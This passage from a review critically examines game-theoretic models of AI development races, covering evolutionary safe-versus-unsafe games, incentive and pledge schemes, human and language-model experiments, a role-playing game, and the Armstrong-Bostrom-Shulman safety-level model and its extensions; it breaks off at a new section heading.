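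Conditional safety, however, spreads once the risk reaches 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are more careful than is best for their joint earnings. Detection can also make developers too careful: if others catch UNSAFE play half the time, "always safe" beats "always unsafe" at every level of risk, though the group would earn more from UNSAFE play whenever the risk is below 0.33. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that in long races a regulator may need to encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

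The figure of 0.25 is somewhat doubtful because the payoff formula gives no risk of disaster to a conditionally safe developer who meets an unsafe one, even though that developer then plays UNSAFE for the rest of the race. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise to 0.5 and the gap would close. The result for races with detection doesn't depend on this assumption, but it does depend on measuring welfare by developers' earnings.

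### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

The same team has since looked for ways to make the dilemma zone safer without slowing the innovation zone. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added safe developers who react to others. A punisher gives up some of its own speed to slow a rival that has just played UNSAFE, for instance by reporting it to the authorities. A rewarder gives up some speed to help a safe developer go faster, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge.

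Punishment reduces UNSAFE play in the dilemma zone, especially when it slows the rival a lot and sets the punisher back only a little. But when the risk is low, such punishment also lets the punisher overtake an unsafe rival and win the prize. SAFE play then spreads in the innovation zone, where the group would earn more from UNSAFE play. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

Rewards avoid that problem. Let r be the speed a rewarder gives and k the speed it loses. Rewarders have the advantage over unsafe developers when

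p_r > 1 − (1 + r − k)/(3s).

With r = 3, k = 1.5 and s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44, which is still above the innovation zone. Rewarders remain rare because ordinary safe developers accept their help without returning it and displace them. Unsafe developers can then displace the safe ones, and the cycle starts again. In most of the dilemma zone, punishment is at least as effective as reward. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk, and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

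Pledges come closer to solving the problem. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let two developers promise each other, before they race, to play SAFE. The promise binds only if both make it. A developer who refuses may play UNSAFE without punishment, while the partner or an outside institution slows down a developer who promises and then plays UNSAFE.

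The most successful strategy in the lower part of the dilemma zone is to pledge, punish cheats, and play UNSAFE against anyone who refuses to pledge. Against a refuser, a developer using this strategy earns 77(1 − p_r), the same as the refuser. Against another developer using the same strategy, it earns 51. Ignoring the small cost of pledging, it therefore does better than refusers whenever 51 exceeds 77(1 − p_r), which is almost exactly when safety is better for the group. In the innovation zone refusers prevail, so nobody suppresses the risk-taking that the group prefers, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk.

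This is the team's most useful result for policy, but the pledge works only under demanding conditions. Partners must notice cheating soon after it happens, and Askell and colleagues doubted that rivals could. Punishment must also slow the cheat more than it slows the punisher. In simulations where it slowed both equally, some developers kept promising safety and breaking their word.

### Developers of unequal influence

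In all these versions, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed about a thousand developers on networks where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the three zones hardly changed. On networks where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, UNSAFE play became much rarer in the dilemma zone of short races but did not disappear.

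In short races, the best-connected developers, or hubs, tended towards safety, and Cimpeanu and colleagues found that they could strengthen this tendency by making hubs always play SAFE. A small number of these "safety zealots" led much of the population to play SAFE too, and did limited damage to innovation when the risk was low. In long races, making only the largest hub a zealot (0.1 percent of the population) was usually enough to make everyone play SAFE, even when the group would have earned more from taking risks.

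The benefit of unequal networks depends on adding up a developer's payoffs from all its races, which makes hubs look very successful, so others copy them. When the team divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results were nearly the same as for the equal population. A regulator might therefore have reason to concentrate on the largest companies if companies imitate the rival with the largest total profit, but less reason if they imitate the one that earns the most per market. The simulations can't show which they do.

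Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, concedes that this line of work studies only the "binary extremes" of safe and unsafe development. He expects mixed strategies to make little difference in short races and more in long ones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested how people play, includes a fourth strategy in its evolutionary model, one that starts UNSAFE and then copies its rival. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tested language models, the most common strategy in a reconstruction of that model is "always unsafe" at a maximum risk of 0.10, the new strategy at 0.60 and "conditionally safe" at 0.90. Conditional play matters in this version, but each move is still either SAFE or UNSAFE.

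### Who pays for a disaster

Han and colleagues assumed that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer. To test this assumption, they let a safe rival lose a share of its earnings too, up to all of them. In short races the thresholds did not change, and they concluded that their results also hold for shared disasters.

The test is weaker than it sounds. A safe developer who meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and earns only 0.6 per round, compared with 51 when both are safe, so taking away the 0.6 can't change much. The test also leaves out any loss beyond the earnings from that race, such as damage to a company's other business or to people outside the industry.

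In long races, UNSAFE play becomes more common when disasters also hurt safe rivals, because being careful no longer protects a developer from a careless one. Han and colleagues count this as a gain in social welfare because developers earn more as a group when they take more risks, but it is a gain only if nobody else is affected.

Adding a larger loss to the short race shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose that whenever anyone plays UNSAFE, a disaster happens with probability p_r and does extra harm on top of the lost earnings. Let h be that harm per developer, measured in units of what a developer earns when both are safe. Safety is then better for everyone taken together when p_r > (s − 1)/(s + h). If the developers bear the harm equally, safety spreads when p_r > (3s − 1)/(3s + h). If outsiders bear it, developers have no reason to take it into account, and the old threshold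 of 1 − 1/(3s) remains. With s = 1.5:

| Extra harm, h | Safety is better above | It spreads above, if developers bear the harm | It spreads above, if outsiders bear the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.78 |

If a disaster would do harm worth ten times the earnings at stake, the innovation zone shrinks to risks below 4 percent. If the public bears that harm, the dilemma zone covers risks from 4 to 78 percent. The warning about over-regulation therefore holds for technologies whose failures mostly ruin their developers, but it is much weaker for those that could do great harm to others. Outsiders may also benefit from faster development. If their benefits rise in proportion to developers' earnings, any given harm counts for less, but the innovation zone still doesn't extend beyond a risk of 33 percent.

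Han and colleagues defend their view of who is at risk in their paper on incentives, where they contrast AI with climate change and say that AI's risks fall more on individual developers or users than on everyone. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) repeats that many of the most severe risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users, and calls for models that include users and regulators. But the basic model doesn't count users' losses.

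Some newer models do include parties other than developers. *Trust or Check?* (2026) describes a repeated game between companies and users, in which trusting a company means checking on it less often. Its main finding is that companies can shift growing risks onto users who trust them completely. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) considers the media as another source of pressure on developers. Adding these parties addresses the narrow idea of welfare more directly than adding another developer strategy would.

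### Copying instead of choosing

Stafford and Trager (2022) raise a more basic objection in a footnote to *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft on sharing technology to prevent races. They say the evolutionary framework does not model strategic choice and instead assumes that natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. In their own model, deploying a new technology always carries some risk, and failures affect the other players. Rivals look ahead, and a laggard can threaten to resume racing if the leader breaks an agreement.

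The objection about choice is correct, because Han and colleagues' developers don't predict what a rival will do next and so can't hold back in the expectation that the rival will too. A conditionally safe developer does retaliate, but only by following a rule. The later paper on pledges partly answers the objection by adding agreements and penalties, but developers still adopt the pledge by copying others who have done well with it.

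The remark about weeding out is less fair, because selection favours unsafe developers in the dilemma zone, which is why the team argues for regulation. The objection is stronger in the compliance zone, where safety wins because careless developers fail and others copy the survivors. This process requires many developers, many races, and disasters that leave someone to learn from them. It may describe start-ups bringing products to market reasonably well, but it poorly describes a few large laboratories or two states racing to build one decisive system, where the first disaster could leave no one to learn from it.

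The 2026 review comes closest to replying to Stafford and Trager when it claims that developers and users may be harmed first. This answers their point about who suffers from a failure, but it has no bearing on whether developers think ahead.

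## The SAFE or UNSAFE game played by people and by language models

Han and colleagues calculated how SAFE and UNSAFE play would spread if developers copied whoever earned more. In two studies from the summer of 2026, players made their own choices in a version of this race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used human players, and *Humans Are More Diverse* used language models.

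### The rules

For the first study, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous competitor. In every round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them 1 step forward, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were the same as in Han and colleagues' examples. The race could first end after round five, with probability 0.2 after that round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 units each.

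A winner or tied player then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

maximum risk × (rounds played UNSAFE / all rounds).

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who won after playing UNSAFE in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

A player who finished behind kept its round earnings, even if it had played UNSAFE. This rule makes losing attractive when the risk is high. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the competitor always plays UNSAFE. A player who does the same will tie and can expect 0.1 × (50 + 9 × 2) = 6.8 units over nine rounds. A conditionally safe player will finish half a step behind and keep 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 units for certain. If a disaster harmed everyone, as in many race models, finishing second would not protect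 a player. The language-model study uses the same rule, so neither study tests how players treat a risk they share.

### What people did

After the first round, participants played UNSAFE 58 percent of the time on average. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play SAFE more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often they played UNSAFE. The data supported neither prediction. The rate of UNSAFE play was 56 percent at both levels of risk.

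They then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which played UNSAFE 64 percent of the time. That is about a third of a standard deviation above the other two groups, and the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The researchers recruited the groups at different times, so the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer significant.

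People therefore responded much less to risk than the evolutionary theory suggests. In a version of the theory where payoffs strongly guide copying, UNSAFE play falls from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 percent to 90 percent. In the version that fits the data best, copying is close to random, and a developer has only a 52 percent chance of copying another whose payoff is 10 units higher.

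The competitor's last move mattered more, at least in analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data. When a participant had just played SAFE in a level race, their odds of playing UNSAFE next were about 1.8 times as high if the competitor had just played UNSAFE rather than SAFE (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 2.7). This would raise a 50 percent chance of playing UNSAFE to about 65 percent.

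Some of this may come from lasting differences between pairs. The regression planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more careless than others throughout the race, gives a lower ratio of 1.3 that narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

### The effect of being behind

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed regression, each step a participant was behind multiplied the odds of playing UNSAFE by 1.34, with a confidence interval from just above 1.00 to 1.80 (p = 0.048). One step would raise a 50 percent chance of playing UNSAFE to 57 percent. If the regression leaves out what the participant did in the first round, the effect is no longer significant (p = 0.11).

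The estimate also applies only when both players chose SAFE in the previous round, which covers fewer than half of the decisions. Adding up the regression's coefficients gives the effect in the other cases:

| Moves in the previous round | Odds of UNSAFE for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both SAFE | × 1.34 |
| Participant SAFE, competitor UNSAFE | × 1.08 |
| Participant UNSAFE, competitor SAFE | × 0.84 |
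| Both UNSAFE | × 0.81 |

The last three figures combine several uncertain estimates, so their exact sizes are unreliable. The change of direction after a participant's own UNSAFE move is better supported, because the term that produces most of that change is significant (p = 0.011). The single effect that Fernández Domingos and Han estimate for all situations is indistinguishable from zero.

They interpret the result as fear of falling behind, but the rules suggest a simpler motive. A participant who is too far behind to catch up can't suffer a setback, so UNSAFE pays more in every remaining round and carries no risk. Someone who calmly worked this out would behave the same way as someone afraid of losing. A new experiment could separate the two motives by applying the setback to losers as well. It would need to test a prediction, made in advance, about the effect of being behind.

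### Language models in the same race

For *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the human experiment, ran the same two-player race with seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano; Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite; and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The title calls them "frontier" models, but most are small, fast versions. Each model played against a copy of itself, producing 60 sequences of moves per model and 420 in all. The team compared these with 340 sequences from people.

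Over the first five rounds, the models played UNSAFE on average between 17 percent of the time (GPT-5-nano) and 83 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), while people played it 56 percent of the time. The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives the percentage of UNSAFE moves, to the nearest whole number, for the five models with published figures at each level of risk, for people after the first round, and for the theory with strong copying.

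| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| Evolutionary theory | 99 | 98 | 2 |

Claude Opus 5 played UNSAFE almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate of 33 percent implies that it also mostly played SAFE at the middle level. Two players trying to maximize their combined payoff would play the same way. Each player can expect 59 units if both always choose SAFE. If both always choose UNSAFE, each can expect 61 units at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. But Claude Opus 5 was playing against a copy of itself, which tends to reason as it does, so these races don't show how it would treat a careless rival.

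Pham and colleagues used a program to group whole sequences by similarity, and it found eleven common patterns in the first five rounds. People's sequences included all eleven, whereas every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two, and 95 percent of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three. The paper's title comes from this contrast, but the comparison favours people because it sets 340 different individuals against 60 runs of one model with one prompt. A larger and more mixed sample will naturally include more patterns. The result is still a warning for anyone who wants to use a single model as a stand-in for a human population.

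### What prompts changed, and whether the models understood

In separate runs with five of the seven models, the team added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the lowest step to the highest raised UNSAFE play by between 50.5 percentage points (GPT-5-nano) and 98.2 points (GPT-5.4-nano). Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no correlation with UNSAFE play (−0.015). The two results aren't directly comparable, because the participants weren't told to take risks. Still, a model's rate of UNSAFE play depends on its prompt, so it is poor evidence of a fixed attitude to safety.

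Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two GPT models. Without a persona, falling behind seemed to affect GPT-5-nano, which played UNSAFE 33 percent of the time when last and 20 percent when leading or tied for the lead. With the boldest personas, it played UNSAFE more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). The team suspects that UNSAFE moves put players in front, so the leaders include more of those who were already inclined to make them. The same could happen among people, which may be one reason the effect of being behind changes direction in the human data.

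A language model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so the team also tested comprehension. They asked a model 41 questions about the rules and the state of a race, using several wordings, and collected 685 answers, of which 59 percent were correct. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and never misread a one-round payoff. But it correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time, updated that state after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17 percent of the time.

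They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not one of the seven. The test shows that a model can get the rules right and still lose track of the race, but not whether the seven models did. Human participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing. Qwen's choices also depended on details that should not matter. When the team replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected Qwen's moves only when P meant SAFE.

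### Intelligence Rising

The human experiment is evidence of how people respond to these particular payoffs, and it counts against any theory in which players adjust sharply to risk. It can't show how a company or a state would behave, because its participants had only a few pounds at stake, could not talk to their competitors, and did not answer to a board, regulator or the public.

Role-playing games add some of what the SAFE or UNSAFE game lacks. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 players form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team divides up its research effort and takes up to two actions of its own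 invention, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often using dice. The players ranged from lay people to specialists, and at least 39 of the games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

Each team that deploys the most advanced kind of AI in the game has to pass a safety check, and if any team fails, the resulting disaster harms everyone. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some players agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had built such a system, and those games often ended better.

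When research was public, the companies nearly always raced, and those close to the finish often left safety work until the last moment. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one team secretly broke it. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to regard such attacks as one of the main dangers of a race. The SAFE-or-UNSAFE model leaves them out, since a player who falls behind can only speed up or accept defeat.

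The games don't show how often any of this would happen outside a game. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and helped write the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, which is partly why the paper uses "quite a few" instead of a number. They also built the game so that companies would outrun any government that failed to act early, so the finding that governments react too slowly is partly an assumption. The players' refusal to delay deployment is more informative because they chose freely, but they did so near the end of a game lasting a few hours, when waiting may have seemed pointless.

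Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, so the result is evidence of how these players imagine Chinese leaders.

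## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman: how much safety each team chooses

Developers in the games above either take precautions in a given round or skip them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (technical report 2013, journal version 2016), Armstrong and colleagues instead let each team choose how much safety to give up. They calculate how much teams would give up and explain why teams tend to give up more when they know more about capabilities.

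### The race

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster.

Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by exactly 1 point, so µ measures how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1.5, the strongest possible team starts 1.5 points ahead of the weakest, which is more than a team can gain by dropping every precaution. If µ is close to 0, the teams differ little in capability, and they end up taking almost no precautions.

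A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

### When teams know nothing

Suppose first that the teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this in 2013, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Because nothing distinguishes the n teams, they all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n.

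Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's system with its own, and both systems succeed with probability s, so the team gains s − (1 − e)s = se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ. The cost is that the wins it would have had anyway, a fraction 1/n of all races, are now less safe by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

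se/µ = 1/n
s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, each chooses 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. Both would be better off at full safety, where each could expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.375. But they could not hold to a level above 0.75. At 0.9, for example, a team that lowered its safety slightly would gain 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 per unit from a better chance of winning and lose only 0.5 per unit from the added risk of disaster.

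### When teams know their own capability, or everyone's

A team that knows its own capability, x, can adjust its safety to it. Suppose there are two teams and both choose s = kx, so that stronger teams are safer. A team's score is then (1 − k)x, which squeezes the scores into a narrower range than the capabilities. Giving up ε of safety now raises the chance of winning by ε/[(1 − k)µ], and the cost is ε × x/µ, because a team of capability x already beats a fraction x/µ of possible rivals. Setting gain equal to cost gives

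kxe/(1 − k) = x
k = 1/(1 + e).

With e = 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses 0.75, the same level every team chose when no team had any information. All weaker teams choose less. The winner's average capability is 1, so its average safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster doubles to 50 percent.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two strongest teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must go below s − Δ. It would rather lose than do so if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which is what the leader's win is worth to it. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being overtaken. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

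The general results are as follows, with safety never rising above 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)]; if µ ≥ e, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

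Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks, in percent.

| Teams | Enmity, e | µ | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25 | 50 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40 | 58 | 54 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

### Why knowledge raises the risk

In the first row, nearly all the increase comes from teams learning their own capability. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, because it would seldom win anyway. Stronger teams expect weak rivals to do this, and cut their own safety to stay ahead.

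Making capabilities public then adds less than 2 percentage points to the risk. With maximum enmity and µ of 1 or less, it adds nothing, because the two formulas give different risks only when the gap between teams can exceed 1. When capabilities are public, safety varies from race to race, from almost none when the leaders are level to complete when one is far ahead. A lead of 1.4 gives no more safety than a lead of 1, so the most lopsided races can't offset the low safety in the closest ones.

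The difference grows with µ. When teams know only their own capability, a race is dangerous only if every team is weak, but when capabilities are public, it is dangerous whenever the top two are close together. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 10, both are too weak for full safety in 4 percent of races, while they are within 1 point of each other in 19 percent. The risk of disaster is about 1 percent with private information and about 10 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high or capability matters a lot, and share more when both are low. They add that secrecy may hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

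### Enmity and the number of teams

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column and changes the order of the last two. A runner-up that would be fairly content with the leader's success is easier to deter, so the leader can choose full safety with a smaller lead. With private information, weak teams still cut corners, and the risk in the two-team example never falls below about 15 percent, even as enmity approaches zero and the teams hardly care who wins. A weak team still prefers to win because it can beat only a weaker team, whose system would be even less safe.

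Bova and colleagues studied one way to reduce enmity, a "windfall clause" under which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. A firm then has less to lose if its rival wins, because the winner keeps less of the prize. Suppose both firms in the first row pledge half the prize, and each values a donated share at 60 percent of a share it keeps. Their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. With public information, the risk of disaster falls from 52 to 36 percent, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.35. Pledging the whole prize would remove the risk and raise the payoff to 0.6. Tan's proposal to share the prize works similarly. But both depend on the winner keeping its word, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a prize might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

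Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk in all the examples where µ is 1.5. When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each team wins less often and so loses less by making its wins unsafe. When capabilities are public, the risk rises because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if µ is high. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

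Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In their formulas, a merger only reduces the number of teams by one, and the merged team's capability still lies between 0 and µ. A real merger might also create a clear leader, which would make a race with public information safer still. Or it might let two trailing teams catch up with the leader, which could make the race more dangerous.

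### When the best team can lose

In the journal version, Armstrong and colleagues added a condition to their advice: "Should these results persist in more realistic models". Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested this by changing one rule. Two states still trade safety for speed, but the higher score no longer guarantees victory. A state's chance of winning is

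1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's and can be negative. The parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Two states with equal, publicly known capabilities show why this matters. Under the original rule they drive each other down to zero safety, because the slightest advantage wins the race. Under the new rule, giving up ε of safety raises the chance of winning by only εm/4. Balancing gain against cost as before gives mse/4 = 1/2, so

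s = 2/(me).

With e = 0.9, each state chooses a safety level of 0.22 at m = 10, 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.74 at m = 3. When m is below about 2.2, both choose full safety. Luck therefore reduces the danger most in close races, where most of the danger lies when capabilities are public. When states know only their own capability, safety rises more slowly as m falls, because the winner usually has a larger lead and a little luck hardly changes its chances.

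In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9), public information is safer than private information when m is below 6. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 65 percent chance of winning, and a state with a lead of 0.5 has a 95 percent chance. So public information can be safer even when a lead strongly affects who wins. The warning against openness depends on the assumption that even a tiny lead decides the race.

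The figure of 6 applies only to this example, which happens to be a balanced one. With the same µ and e, the 2013 formulas put the risk at about 49 percent whether information is private or public, so it took little to tip the comparison. In a race where capability counts for more, public information starts at a larger disadvantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a condition for public information to be riskier when the higher score always wins, but it contains a cube where the 2013 formulas give a square. The corrected condition is

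µ > [(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e),

for any µ of at least 1 + e. With e = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.67. The two-team example with half the enmity, where µ is 1.5, therefore falls just short of the point where public information becomes the more dangerous again.

Two results from 2013 still hold. Knowing their own capability never makes states safer than knowing nothing, and higher enmity never makes them safer. But the risk that remained at very low enmity disappears when even a weak state has some chance of beating a strong one, so safety rises to its maximum as enmity approaches zero.

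### Is a real race decisive?

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it is low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology refines an old one. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the remaining work would take. It spent heavily on speed and later went ahead with the Trinity test, although the physicist Edward Teller still feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

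By this test, AI may have become more decisive as companies moved from looking for a method to improving successive versions of similar systems. That would weaken the case for publishing capabilities. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues were inclined toward the opposite view, warning that hype about language models could persuade states that a race was more decisive than it was. Their model can't settle which view is right, because they take m as given and assume that both states know it.

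They also compare the results with four historical cases. The United States built missiles quickly in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union, which kept its real progress secret. It sped up its satellite programme after Sputnik made it public that the two countries were close in the race. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a wider race, and many countries that know they are far behind have stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

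The cases fit the predictions but are weak evidence for them. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and two of them mainly show how fast a country built something, not how much safety it gave up. Building more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 may have been dangerous, but we can't tell from that whether each missile was less safe. The treaty also offers technology in return for restraint and threatens penalties for breaking it, so a known gap in capability isn't the only reason countries stay out of the race.

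### What the model holds fixed

In the original model, only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the outcome depend on a weighted average of both states' safety levels, for instance because both run risky tests along the way. In the example where nobody knows anything, giving the two states equal weight halves the safety each chooses, from 0.75 to 0.375, and raises the risk from 25 to 62.5 percent. Each state chooses less safety because it now gets only half the benefit of its own precautions but still bears the full burden of taking them.

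This seems to contradict Papenhausen's point that a dangerous second system makes pausing more attractive. The two arguments differ in how they combine the systems' risks. If both states' systems have to be safe, instead of safe on average, each state in this example still chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk rises to 44 percent only because there are two chances of failure. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) likewise makes the risk depend on every player's safety, and it gives each player its own loss from a disaster.

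If the teams' enmities differ and capabilities are public, the e in Δ/e is the runner-up's enmity, because the leader's safety is limited by how tempted the runner-up is to cut safety and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if the runner-up's enmity is 1, and 0.6 if it is 0.5. The leader's own enmity makes no difference. A leader could therefore make the race safer by convincing its closest rival that it would use victory well, even if its own view of that rival stayed the same.

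Emery-Xu and colleagues instead vary how much each team minds a disaster. They suppose that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, partly because research on war finds democracies more careful about casualties. An autocracy then cuts more corners, and a democracy racing against it chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. The democracy's response follows from the model, but the claim about how autocracies view a technological disaster is an assumption.

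Because the game is static, teams also choose their safety only once. In the discussion below *A model of AI development*, a forum post announcing the report, an early reader wondered what would happen if the race had several rounds and each round's choices revealed what a team believed about capabilities and risks. Openness could then have a benefit that the 2013 model leaves out, since a team can reward a rival's restraint only if the team can see it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace in dynamic races. They also find a drawback to openness, because quicker detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

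Finally, the model assumes that safety always slows a team down, and that each unit of safety slows it by the same amount. Another reader of the forum post objected that accidents and security failures also damage a developer's reputation, so precautions can make up for the delay they cause. If safety attracted enough customers or staff to do that, teams would have no reason to cut it. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues call the constant trade-off "restrictive", along with the assumption that teams know exactly how much protection a precaution provides. They expect a risk-averse state to invest less in safety if it is unsure whether the research will work.

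If full safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole point in the original model, the race behaves exactly as if µ had doubled. The two-team risks then fall from 25, 50 and 52 percent to 0, 15 and 30 percent, as shown in the last row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues thought there was little anyone could do about µ, apart from favouring lines of research where taking risks brings little advantage. But research that reduces how much precautions lower a team's score would have the same effect as raising µ, and in this model raising µ never makes a disaster more likely.

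## Stafford, Trager and Dafoe: when safer technology does not lower the risk

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race can trade safety for speed, but they can't wait for the technology to become safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) add that option in *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies*. In each period, two states decide whether to deploy a technology or learn more about it first. In this model, making a dangerous technology safer can raise the total risk of disaster, and the risk can fall when a hostile laggard catches up.

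The November 2022 draft, still marked preliminary, appears to be the latest version. Dafoe's list of selected publications doesn't include a journal version.

### How the race works

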